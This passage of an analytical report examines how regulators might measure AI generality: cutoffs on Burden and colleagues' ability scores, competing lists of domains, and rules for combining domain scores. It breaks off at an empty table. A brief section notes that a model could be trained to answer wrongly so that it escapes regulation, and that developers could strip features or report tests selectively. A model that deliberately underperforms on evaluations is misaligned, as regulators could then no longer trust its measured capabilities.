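Burden and colleagues applied their procedure to the 15 models that Zhou and colleagues had tested. The newest came out in early 2025, and the best current models are far stronger, so the results illustrate how the procedure works but don't show what AI can do now. The distilled Qwen models are Alibaba models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained on the outputs of its own larger model, R1.

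The table shows each model's share of correct answers on all questions, its average ability score across the four domains, and its verdict at each of three cutoffs.

| Model | Correct answers | Average score | General at 3.5? | General at 4.0? | General at 4.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 84.3% | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1-mini | 77.0% | 4.44 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 74.8% | 4.40 | Yes | Yes | No |
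| Distilled Qwen, 14 billion | 69.8% | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 71.3% | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 68.3% | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 55.5% | 3.68 | Yes | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 64.5% | 3.63 | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 35.3% | 2.85 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 46.3% | 2.63 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 37.8% | 2.35 | No | No | No |
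| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 41.4% | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.6% | 1.61 | No | No | No |
| Davinci-002 | 15.7% | 0.90 | No | No | No |
| Babbage-002 | 10.2% | 0.57 | No | No | No |

Eight models are general at a cutoff of 3.5, four at 4.0 and one at 4.5. Burden and colleagues also tried geometric and harmonic means, which penalise weak domains more heavily, but this did not change the verdicts at these three cutoffs because most models have fairly even scores.

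Burden and colleagues describe 4.0 as the point at which models that people intuitively consider general-purpose, such as GPT-4o, qualify. But in their own table GPT-4o averages 3.90, with a geometric mean of 3.87 and a harmonic mean of 3.84. They tried cutoffs in steps of 0.25, and the highest one that GPT-4o passes is 3.75. The error matters because they also give 4.0 as an example of a "clearly justified reference point", and a regulator who adopted it to cover GPT-4o would exempt that model instead.

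The 14-billion-parameter Qwen passes at 4.0, while Llama-3.1-405B, which is 29 times larger, fails. Yet the two models answered almost the same share of questions correctly, and GPT-4o, which also fails, got slightly more right than the Qwen. The choice of domains explains most of this, because the four domains test reasoning but not knowledge. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge scores depend mainly on a model's size and are lower in small and distilled models. Training a model to reason at length before it answers raises its logic and mathematics scores, even if the model is small. The smallest Qwen got fewer questions right than GPT-3.5-Turbo but still has a much higher score, 2.85 against 2.30.

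The test setup probably also helped the distilled models. They could write up to 16,384 tokens per answer, as could o1 and o1-mini, while Llama and GPT-4o had a limit of 2,000. Reasoning models need a higher limit, but Burden and colleagues ask for fixed settings in their own testing rules, and the data they used don't meet that standard. Zhou and colleagues also ran o1 at its lowest reasoning effort, so its score, the highest in the table, may be too low.

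A cutoff of 4.0 would fit badly with the rest of EU policy because it would exclude Llama-3.1-405B, which the Commission's compute threshold easily covers. A model with 405 billion parameters reaches that threshold after about 41 billion tokens of training, a tiny amount of text for a model of that size.

GPT-3.5 fails even at a cutoff of 3.5, which is harder to justify. It powered ChatGPT at launch, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put it at G.3 on their scale, and most people would call it general-purpose, if not especially good. To include it, a regulator would have to lower the cutoff to 2.30, and 12 of the 15 models would then count as general, including one with only 1.5 billion parameters. Burden and colleagues concentrated on cutoffs between 3 and 4 to limit how many models would qualify. That aim is understandable for a regulator, but it means they had a view about how many models to regulate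 before they measured generality. GPT-3.5 also attempts the same kinds of task as GPT-4o but does them worse, so a cutoff that separates the two mostly measures skill.

### Counting passes instead of averaging

The other way to combine the results is to compare each domain score with the bar and count the passes. Burden and colleagues tried this and found that several models change status when the required number of passes changes by one. They give the averages as numbers but show the domain scores only in charts. The averages are still enough to settle many cases.

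Under an "all domains" rule with a bar of 4.0, a model fails if any score is below 4.0. Eleven of the 15 models average less than 4.0, so each must have at least one such score and fails. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen averages 4.13 but also fails. If all of its scores were at least 4.0, its arithmetic and harmonic means could differ by no more than about 0.02. They differ by 0.04, so at least one score must be below 4.0. Only o1, o1-mini and the largest Qwen could pass. With a bar of 3.5, at most seven models could pass, and with a bar of 4.5, only o1 could.

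Burden and colleagues consider this rule too harsh, because even the best models have occasional blind spots. One possibility they suggest is requiring a pass in three of the four domains. With a bar of 4.0, GPT-4o is the only one of the 11 lower-scoring models that could pass under this looser rule, depending on how its scores are spread. The two invented sets of scores below both produce exactly the averages in the published table (3.90, 3.87 and 3.84).

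| Invented domain scores for GPT-4o | Domains at 4.0 or above | Three-of-four verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 4.15, 4.15, 4.15, 3.15 | 3 | General |
| 4.4, 4.4, 3.4, 3.4 | 2 | Not general |

The rule could also help the highest-scoring models. With a threshold of 4.5, o1-mini and the largest Qwen both fail on their averages, but either could pass in three of the four domains if its weakness were confined to one. Llama-3.1-405B could not do this even with a threshold of 4.0, because its three averages are too close together to be consistent with three passes and one very low score.

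A three-of-four rule is a sensible way to tolerate one weak domain, but it conflicts with the reason for choosing these domains. Burden and colleagues call them a minimum set that they think is necessary for a general-purpose model. If all four are necessary, a model that fails one shouldn't qualify. Burden and colleagues also count the domains inconsistently. They describe the experiment as requiring some number of passes "out of 5 domains", but their chart goes up to six, with comprehension, expression, logic and quantity scored separately. Three passes out of four and three out of six are very different standards, and a law would have to specify which one applies.

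### What a regulator would still have to supply

Burden and colleagues deliberately recommend no cutoff. They think the arithmetic mean may be reasonable because it is simple, but they leave the choice of formula, pass rule and cutoff to the authorities, who should review the cutoff as models improve. The procedure therefore doesn't settle the hardest part of the legal definition, which is how wide "wide" is and how good "competent" is.

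The scale is also unfinished. The plan is to convert each demand level into a human success rate, so that about one person in 100 could answer a level 2 question, one in 1,000 a level 3 question, and one in 10,000 a level 4 question. The experiments use the unconverted levels, which are sometimes far from those targets. For example, one level 2 question asks how long a picture 4 cm wide and 6 cm long becomes when it is enlarged to a width of 10 cm, which far more than one adult in 100 can work out. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) attempts the conversion, using language models to help estimate success rates for the world population. Until a regulator has a reliable conversion, a cutoff of 4.0 doesn't correspond to a fixed human success rate.

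The top of the scale also needs work, because the set contains very few good questions at level 5 or above and o1 had already passed that level in late 2024. Zhou and colleagues propose a second rubric that would divide the hardest questions into levels from 5 to 10. This should leave older models' scores almost unchanged, an advantage over most benchmarks that become too easy.

The questions come from public benchmarks, so a model may have seen the answers in training and look more able than it is. A company could also train its model to get enough answers wrong to escape regulation. Burden and colleagues recommend controlled test conditions and regular replacement of questions, but they acknowledge that small differences near a cutoff are hard to handle and open to gaming. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, a drop of 0.14 in its average score would be enough to escape a cutoff of 4.0.

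## Dividing competence into domains

Burden and colleagues' choice of four domains strongly affected which models passed their test. Every breadth count has this problem, because it depends on where one domain ends and the next begins, even when nobody disputes what a system can do.

Suppose an AI office assistant passes 11 of 40 tasks. The evaluator groups the tasks into 12 domains and the domains into four categories. The assistant passes a domain if it passes more than half of the domain's tasks, and a category if it passes more than half of the category's domains.

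| Category | Tasks passed in each domain | Domains passed | Category result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Writing 2 of 3, translation 2 of 3, speech 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | Pass |
| Analysis | Mathematics 2 of 3, programming 2 of 3, planning 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | Pass |
| Knowledge | Science 2 of 3, tax law 1 of 1, medicine 0 of 4 | 2 of 3 | Pass |
| Perception and movement | Vision 0 of 4, hearing 0 of 4, handling objects 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | Fail |

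The assistant is competent in 3 of 4 categories, 6 of 12 domains or 11 of 40 tasks. If the law treats a system as general when it passes at least half of the entries on a list, the assistant is general on the lists of 4 and 12 but narrow on the list of 40. Broad categories raise its score because it can pass a category while failing parts of it. It gets full credit for language, for example, although it can't handle speech. Merging domains can also lower a score. The assistant passes both writing and translation, so an evaluator who treated them as one domain would count 5 of 11, just under half.

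The same thing happens with real lists. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compares its 220 published work tasks with O*NET, the US database of occupations. They cover 71% of O*NET's skills (25 of 35), 63% of its work activities (26 of 41) and 14% of its tasks (208 of 1,470, presumably those for the occupations tested).

Evaluators mostly take their lists of domains from the abilities psychologists test in people, the jobs people do, or existing benchmarks.

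### Human cognitive abilities

Lists of abilities usually come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on more than a century of studies in which psychologists gave many different tests to the same people. They analyzed the results with factor analysis, a statistical method that finds groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. In the theory, a general factor sits above broad abilities such as memory, which divide into narrow ones such as remembering pairs of items. Most major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have followed the theory since the 2000s.

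*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted the theory to AI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it scores a model in ten domains worth ten points each.

| Domain | Example of a test | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Name the Big Five personality traits | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
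| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a 14-day trip around the available flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses of a pencil, and avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the path through a maze | 0 | 4 |
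| Auditory processing | Judge whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy as much text as possible in 60 seconds | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

These scores are old. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a year later the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models. *Coherence-based measure of AGI* gives GPT-5 about 24%, but it applies a different formula to the same domain scores, without new tests.

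The totals depend heavily on how the list divides the mind, even when GPT-5's answers stay the same. Memory takes up three of the ten domains, and GPT-5 does badly in all three. If an evaluator merged them into one domain and averaged the resulting eight, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 65%. If the evaluator instead merged knowledge, literacy and mathematics, on the grounds that people learn all of them at school, the score would fall to 47%.

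Psychology doesn't settle which division is right. Burnell and colleagues also drew on research into human cognition but arrived at a different set of ten faculties. Their list has separate faculties for attention, learning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and social cognition, but none for speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. They include world knowledge, on which GPT-5 scored nine out of ten, under memory, the rest of which was GPT-5's weakest area.

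A list of abilities is most useful when the evaluator wants to find weaknesses. It is short, doesn't depend on the current job market, and tests for gaps that developers can otherwise work around. Hendrycks and colleagues point out, for example, that a model with no lasting memory can appear to have one if its users paste in all the relevant documents every time.

The weakness of such a list is that its boundaries come from differences between people and may not apply to models. Human psychology treats working memory as one broad ability, but GPT-5 got full marks for it with text and none with sound. It also treats auditory processing as one broad ability, but GPT-5 got full marks for transcribing speech and none for hearing the individual sounds in words, for rhythm or for musical judgment.

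Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) make a related objection in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* to the "ascription fallacy", their term for inferring from a human-level result that a system works as a human does. Their main case is Centaur, a Llama model that its developers fine-tuned on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments to predict people's choices. On one standard decision task, language models that lacked this training and had only looked up information about the task sometimes predicted people's choices about as well. Matching human behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system works as a human does.

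The objection matters even if a regulator doesn't need a model to think like a person, because a domain test samples only a few tasks and assumes that the ability behind them carries over to the rest. Psychologists have a lot of evidence for that assumption in people, but evaluators have much less for models, and GPT-5's results with sound are evidence against it.

A regulator would also have trouble with the scoring. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but they don't supply a fixed set of questions, and they accept that different people could give the same model different scores. That is fine for research, but a company and a regulator could disagree in good faith by enough to change a verdict.

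### Occupations and economic tasks

OpenAI's GDPval divides competence by occupation. Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP: professional services, health care, retail, finance, wholesale, manufacturing, government, real estate and information. From each sector they chose the mostly digital occupations with the highest total wages. They counted an occupation as mostly digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, with tasks weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

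Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, 30 for each occupation. A typical task takes about seven hours. Experts from the same occupation graded the 220 published tasks by comparing unlabelled work by models and professionals, spending more than an hour on each comparison. The best model in the 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional 47.6% of the time. In a later update, the top model reached roughly 74%.

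Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval and ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with an Elo rating of 1,866. On the previous version of the test, in September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5.1 ahead of Claude Opus 5 by 1,853 to 1,824, a gap within the margin of error. Elo ratings rank models against each other using head-to-head comparisons. They don't measure how many occupations a model can match a professional in, which a regulator would need to know for a breadth count.

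A list of occupations makes most sense for a law concerned with AI replacing workers, as Aguirre's proposal is. People already understand what an accountant or an editor does, and the US Department of Labor maintains the underlying database, so AI companies don't control it.

But jobs overlap. GDPval has separate entries for real estate brokers and real estate sales agents, and most of its 44 occupations involve writing documents. A model that learns to write better reports could gain credit in many of them at once, which would look like a large increase in breadth if breadth is measured by counting occupations.

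A pass also covers only part of the job. The tasks leave out physical work, conversations with other people, proprietary software and anything that relies heavily on unwritten know-how. A model that passed in nursing would have shown it can do a nurse's paperwork. The tasks come with full instructions, and when Patwardhan and colleagues cut these to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context.

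The evidence for any single occupation is also thin. The published set has five tasks per occupation, so each task accounts for 20 percentage points of an occupation's score, and expert graders agree with each other only 71% of the time. Patwardhan and colleagues report results by occupation, which vary widely, but a regulator would want many more tasks before ruling that a model is competent at a particular job.

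The choice of occupations is also disputed. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), in *GDPx*, call it a mistake to build a general-purpose benchmark on shares of GDP or on O*NET. They expect AI revenue to come first from a few sectors that can make good use of the best models, so they test models in eleven: chip design, hardware design, cybersecurity, biology, finance, quantitative trading, law, materials science, software engineering, AI alignment and AI that improves itself. They deliberately leave out government and real estate, two of GDPval's nine sectors. The best model scores 12% on GDPx.

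That score isn't comparable with GDPval's 74%, because the tasks are much harder and are scored differently. But both lists cover economically valuable work, and a regulator could reach opposite verdicts on the same model depending on which list it adopted. Kan and colleagues' list seems a poor choice for measuring breadth. It separates quantitative trading from finance and chip design from hardware design, which is reasonable for identifying lucrative work but makes most of the domains technical.

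### Benchmark suites

The easiest list of domains to use is a collection of existing benchmarks. Evaluators can run it on a new model quickly and compare the result with those of many earlier models, which neither of the other approaches currently allows. Grading a GDPval task properly takes hours of expert time, while a program can mark a mathematics answer immediately.

As a result, test suites concentrate on tasks that a program can mark. One survey that Lassiter and Bent describe sorts the environments in agent benchmarks into code, the web, operating systems, mobile devices, science and games. The launch page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* has a similar emphasis. It reports 98% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 99.9% on the puzzle environments of ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test, along with strong results on computer use, coding and science. A model could achieve all of these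 remarkable results and still be very bad at teaching a class or settling a dispute between neighbours.

Developers also choose which tests to report. According to EconoTimes (2026), a news site, the announcement contained no GDPval score, although OpenAI created that test and defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work. The omission may have an innocent explanation, but a regulator would still need to decide which tests are reported, because a company trying to stay below a threshold could report only the domains where its model is weak.

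Benchmark suites also change. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis updated its Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, by replacing three that the top models had largely mastered. This is sensible for ranking models, since a test that every model passes can't separate them, but it is a bad way to count the domains in which a model is competent. Suppose a model passes seven of ten benchmarks, and the evaluator replaces three of the seven with harder ones that the model fails. It now passes four of ten and looks narrower, even though its abilities haven't changed.

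### Degrees of generality as shares of a list

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale from G.0 to G.5 in effect ranks systems by the share of domains they cover. Its only numerical boundary is between G.3 (several domains) and G.4 ("the majority"), because a majority must mean more than half. A regulator could use that boundary as a cutoff, but would first need a list of domains.

GPT-5's generality level depends on how the evaluator divides the domains. If the pass mark is six out of ten in each domain, GPT-5 passes five of the ten domains (knowledge, literacy, mathematics, reasoning and hearing). That isn't a majority, so it belongs at G.3. Merging the three memory domains would give it five passes out of eight and move it up to G.4. Merging the three school subjects instead would give it three out of eight.

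Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's objection to a simple split between narrow and general still stands, because a yes-or-no label hides how general a system is. They argue that the degree of generality helps to decide whether rules for a single sector are enough or cross-sector rules are needed, and that more general agents could displace a wider part of the workforce. But the middle of their scale is also coarse. They put both ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at G.3, although Claude could operate a computer and carry out much longer sequences of actions.

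Under Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's definitions, tasks belong to one domain if they "share a common structure and type of objective", as board games do, while separate domains call on different cognitive capabilities. This rule works well for chess and draughts but less well for Waymo's self-driving cars, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put at G.2 because they count driving as a single domain. Recognising a cyclist, planning a route and obeying traffic law have little structure in common, so someone could apply the same rule and place the cars at G.3.

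### Testing whether two domains are distinct

Whether two domains are distinct is partly an empirical question, so an evaluator can use three kinds of evidence to help answer it instead of only arguing about definitions.

One reason to count two domains separately is that systems fail in them in different ways, as when a model writes good contracts but bad poems and its mistakes in the two have nothing in common. If the same mistake ruins both, the evaluator has probably counted one weakness twice. GDPval's results suggest that its occupations overlap a good deal in this respect. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost to human experts most often because they hadn't followed instructions fully, and GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors. Neither problem is specific to one occupation. The evaluator should also match the tests for difficulty, since a model may pass an easy test and fail a hard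 one in the same domain.

Another test is whether the domains respond separately to training. The evaluator trains a model on one domain and checks whether its score on the other changes. In Zhou and colleagues' results, for example, reasoning training raised logic and mathematics scores together, while knowledge depended mainly on model size, which supports merging the first two and keeping knowledge separate. Prompting can provide similar evidence without further training. Patwardhan and colleagues gave GPT-5 advice about checking its documents that wasn't specific to any occupation, and graders preferred its work 5 percentage points more often.

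Training can also divide what looks like a single ability into separate domains. Lassiter and Bent report a claim that agents trained on spatial tasks at one scale fail at another, so that a system trained for surgical stitching would fail at urban planning. If that is right, "spatial reasoning" covers at least two domains. The example isn't very convincing, though, because stitching and urban planning differ in far more than scale. A better test would compare tasks that differ only in scale.

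The last kind of evidence is weak correlation across models. If a model's rank in one domain does little to predict its rank in another, the two domains are probably distinct. The results so far are mixed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 dominates new industry benchmarks at a steep premium* reports that one model led all six of Artificial Analysis' industry indices, which suggests a lot of overlap. It also reports that models below the top tier ranked differently from one industry to another. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 was first on the overall Intelligence Index but only 13th on Artificial Analysis' legal-work leaderboard, with a score of 7.2%.

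Correlations between abilities can mislead because newer models tend to be better at nearly everything. A comparison of models from 2023 with models from 2026 would show a strong correlation between almost any two abilities, including unrelated ones. Comparing models of similar overall strength reduces this problem but leaves fewer models to compare.

When these tests disagree, the response to training probably deserves the most weight. It shows whether a developer could build a system with one ability and not the other, which is close to what a regulator wants to know. Correlations, by contrast, depend on which models are on the market. None of these tests gives a permanent answer. Working memory for text and for sound were separate in GPT-5, but they might not be in a model trained on both from the start. A list of domains written into a statute would therefore need regular review, and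 each review could change the legal status of models that had not themselves changed.

### Physical skills, memory and social abilities

Many lists leave out physical skills. Hendrycks and colleagues exclude movement and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the quality of its motors and sensors. GDPval also excludes manual work. Burnell and colleagues include motor movements as one of several kinds of output. Language models can now sensibly take tests of physical skills. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) includes results from an early benchmark of how well models understand, plan and act in the real world, on which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79, GPT-6.2 Sol 78 and Claude Fable 5.2 75.

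Physical skills probably shouldn't be on a list that decides whether a model is general. If a model passes eight of ten domains, adding five physical domains that it fails would lower its score from 80% to 53%, even if it could do almost any job on a computer. A regulator worried about robots could test physical skills separately and apply separate rules to systems that have them.

Memory is harder to classify because it affects how well a system does other tasks, especially those that last for days, but isn't a kind of task that people are hired to do, as translation is. How well a system remembers also depends on the test setup, because a model that forgets everything between conversations can keep notes in a file if the setup allows it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide a weakness. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. This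 second approach suits a regulator better, since the people affected by a system won't care whether it remembered their address or looked it up.

The simplest solution is to leave memory off the list of domains and include some long tasks in every domain. A model that can't remember would then fail the ones that depend on memory. If memory had its own entry, or three as in Hendrycks and colleagues' list, a forgetful model could count as less general than one with a better memory, even if both could do just as many kinds of work.

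Social abilities have the strongest claim to a place on the list of domains. People negotiate, teach, comfort and persuade for a living, and manipulating people into harmful acts is one of the four precursor skills in ControlAI's draft bill. Yet Hendrycks and colleagues spread social skills across knowledge, vision and reasoning. The largest share they identifiably receive is two points out of 100, for working out what other people believe, so a system that excelled at manipulation would gain very little from it. GDPval leaves out communication between people. Burnell and colleagues treat social cognition as a separate domain but list it among the areas that most lack good benchmarks, so a regulator who included it today would first have to commission the tests.

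## Weighting and combining domain scores

Two reasonable rules for combining the same domain scores can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model meets a legal threshold for generality.

### Five rules and two systems

Two hypothetical systems are each scored from 0 to 100 in five domains, and both average 60. The first scores 60 in every domain. The second scores 90 in writing, 90 in programming, 70 in mathematics, 40 in vision and 10 in memory.

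| Rule | Calculation | Even system | Uneven system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Add the n scores and divide by n | 60 | 60 |
| Geometric mean | Multiply the n scores and take the nth root | 60 | 46.9 |
| Harmonic mean | Divide n by the sum of 1/score | 60 | 31.0 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 60 | 10 |
| Count of passes | Count the scores of 50 or more | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

If the cutoff is 50 for the first four rules and a majority of domains for the count, the even system is general under all five. The uneven system is general under the arithmetic mean and the count, but narrow under the other three. Its low memory score is the main reason, accounting for about 62% of the sum of reciprocals in the harmonic mean.

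The count depends on where the competence bar is set as well as on how even the scores are. With a bar of 65, the even system passes in no domains, while the uneven one still passes in three of five. Da Pelo and colleagues give half a point for a domain that a system partly covers. This reduces the jump at the bar, but a system that partly covers ten domains then ties with one that fully covers five.

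### What the law is afraid of

The rules differ mainly in whether a high score in one domain can make up for a low score in another. The arithmetic mean allows this at a fixed rate, so ten extra points in programming cancel ten lost in memory. The geometric and harmonic means allow it less and less as the low score approaches zero, and the minimum doesn't allow it at all. The count ignores points above the passing score, so a high score in one domain can't turn a fail in another into a pass.

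Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, accepts letting strength in one domain offset weakness in another when an index only describes a system, but not when a single failure rules out the intended use. For example, a legal research tool that cites cases nobody can find isn't acceptable just because it is good with numbers.

The Human Development Index, which the United Nations uses to compare countries on income, education and life expectancy, is a precedent for combining domain scores. VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* explains that the index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean so that its three parts would no longer be perfect substitutes. As a side effect, the same gain in the life expectancy score now adds more to the index in a rich, well-schooled country than in a poor one. Likewise, the same gain in translation would raise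 a geometric breadth score more for a model that was already strong in other domains.

How a law should combine domain scores depends on which systems the legislator fears. A system that can do nine kinds of work out of ten could displace a lot of people and might help with many kinds of crime, even if it did the tenth badly. A legislator worried about that system should use the arithmetic mean or a count. The minimum makes sense only if the concern is a machine that has every ability and could replace a person completely.

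Researchers call the geometric and harmonic means strict because they make a high score harder to get. In a law that regulates high-scoring models, however, they are lenient, because they exempt more models. Burden and colleagues accordingly suggest them for regulators who want to be cautious about applying the general-purpose label.

### The coherence-based measure

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that averaging domain scores hides failures that should disqualify a system from being called general. Human abilities depend on one another. For example, reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs long-term memory. The weakest part of an engineered system also often limits the whole. Fourati therefore wants a measure that requires adequate ability in every essential domain.

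The measure uses a family of averages called generalised means. For n scores s₁ to sₙ and an exponent p, the mean is:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and setting it to −1 gives the harmonic mean. The formula approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the minimum as p falls towards minus infinity. Fourati averages M(p) over the range from p = −1 to p = 1 by dividing the area under its curve by the width of the range. The result equals the arithmetic mean if a system scores the same in every domain, and is lower if its scores are uneven, because M(p) then falls as p decreases.

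Fourati applied this to the ten domain scores that Hendrycks and colleagues published for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Formula | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Area-under-the-curve score | 7% | 24% |

The 58% is one point above the total in Hendrycks and colleagues' table, which makes no real difference. The 16% is more of a problem because it depends on how zeros are handled. GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces every zero with one millionth of full marks. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to 39% and its final score from 24% to about 36%. Using one billionth would lower the geometric mean to 8%. No test of GPT-5 can determine which value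 is right, so a regulator using this measure would have to write one into the rules.

The measure is also extremely sensitive to the weakest domain. Fourati simulated a successor to GPT-5 whose only improvement was a rise in memory storage from 0 to 30. This raised the arithmetic mean by three points, but it raised the area-under-the-curve score from about 24% to about 54%. If such a model scored just above a legal cutoff, its developer could remove the memory feature to get below it. That would more than halve the score while leaving nearly all of the model's other abilities intact, and customers could then restore the memory with outside software.

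Fourati offers some outside support for the lower figures. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10%, which is closer to GPT-5's 24% than to its 58%. This is weak evidence, because the percentages measure different things and any formula that lowers a score will bring it closer to the results of some hard test.

A second experiment, on 17 benchmarks, has a related problem. GPT-5.1 averages 58% on them, but its harmonic mean is only 11%, mostly because it scored 1% on MathArena Apex, a set of exceptionally hard contest problems. Without Apex, its harmonic mean would be 28%. Failing Apex doesn't mean a model lacks mathematical ability in the way that GPT-5 lacked memory storage, and GPT-5.1 scored 94% on another mathematics contest in the same set. Reynolds points out that scaling two tests from zero to one doesn't make equal scores mean equal ability.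 This is a bigger problem for strict formulas than for the arithmetic mean, because low scores affect them more.

### Why the means agreed on four domains but not on ten

On Burden and colleagues' four text domains, the three means were almost the same. GPT-4o's, for example, were 3.90, 3.87 and 3.84.

When scores are fairly close together, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean by roughly the variance divided by twice the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is lower by about double that. GPT-4o's figures therefore imply that its domain scores typically differed from their average by about half a level, or 12% of the average. GPT-5's ten scores typically differed from their average of 57 by 31 points, or 55% of the average. The gap between the means grows with the square of this spread.

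GPT-5's zero on memory storage makes its geometric and harmonic means over all ten domains exactly zero, unless a minimum positive score is substituted. Over the other nine domains, its arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means are 63%, 58% and 53%. A regulator could tolerate those differences, although they would still matter near a cutoff.

The means therefore agreed because of the four domains chosen, not because the formulas generally give similar results. All four domains involved text, some questions counted towards several scores, and none tested memory. Burden and colleagues say that a model with a pronounced weakness would make the means differ. A regulator who used a longer list of domains could be wrong to assume that the means would still agree.

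How domains are divided also matters more under strict rules. GPT-5 scored 70% for reasoning because it did well on most parts of the domain, but it scored zero for adapting to unstated rules. When Fourati combined the parts with a geometric mean, using the published weights and the same tiny floor, the score fell to 19%. Almost any system will score zero on something, and finer divisions expose more of these zeros.

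### Choosing the weights

Most indices give each component equal weight. Hendrycks and colleagues do the same to prioritise breadth, though they accept that other weights could be reasonable. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to building indices that rank countries, warns that weighting components equally is still a choice of weights. Equal weights also give the most total weight to the ability that is split into the most components, which in Hendrycks and colleagues' list is memory.

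Equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. GPT-5's total is 30 points higher than GPT-4's, and 19 of those points come from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Speed and the two long-term memory domains contribute nothing to the difference, because both models scored the same in them.

**Economic value.** A regulator concerned about jobs could weight each domain by its share of the economy. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) does this for GDPval's 44 occupations. It divides each sector's share of GDP among the sector's occupations by employment, so an occupation with 30% of the workers in a sector that has 10% of the weight would get 3%. The weights leave out wages because the paper's scores already include them, and counting them twice would give well-paid occupations extra influence. A breadth score based on passes and fails doesn't include wages, so a regulator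 would have to decide separately whether an hour of a lawyer's work should count for more than an hour of a clerk's. Economic weights also reward size instead of variety, so a model that mastered one large sector could outscore a model that was competent in several small ones.

A safety regulator might give the most weight to dangerous abilities such as hacking or designing pathogens. Suppose a system scores 95 in hacking and 5 in each of nine other domains. Its average is 14 with equal weights, but 50 if hacking carries half the total. The system is equally narrow in both cases, so the weighted score no longer measures generality. Hendrycks and colleagues list AI that could cause a pandemic or run a cyberwar separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive first. A separate rule for each dangerous ability would handle such systems better than a weight inside a breadth score.

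If two domains measure nearly the same ability, equal weights count that ability twice. An evaluator can correct for this by reducing the weight of each domain, but the OECD advises against doing so based on correlation alone. In its example, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003, but the two might still reflect different aspects of how firms adopt technology.

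Statistical weights can distort a breadth score. In another study for the Joint Research Centre, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren propose weights for identifying the most capable models under the EU AI Act, rather than the most general ones. They use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that varies most across a group of models. This method gives most weight to tests whose scores rise and fall together, and little to a test whose scores move independently. A breadth score needs the reverse, because an independent test adds the most information about range. The problem makes little difference in their data, where the weights on four benchmarks are between 23% and 26%.

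### Moving a model across the cutoff

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weights because some abilities matter more than others. A slow system can still learn and reason over time, but one that can't store anything new can't build on its experience. Reynolds proposes weighting each ability partly by how closely it tracks general intelligence in people and partly by whether other abilities depend on it. The illustrative weights are 14% for reasoning, 7% for memory storage and 6% for speed.

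The table applies these weights to GPT-5's scores, with an invented cutoff of 60.

| Domains | Equal weights | Points for GPT-5 | Reynolds' weights | Points for GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
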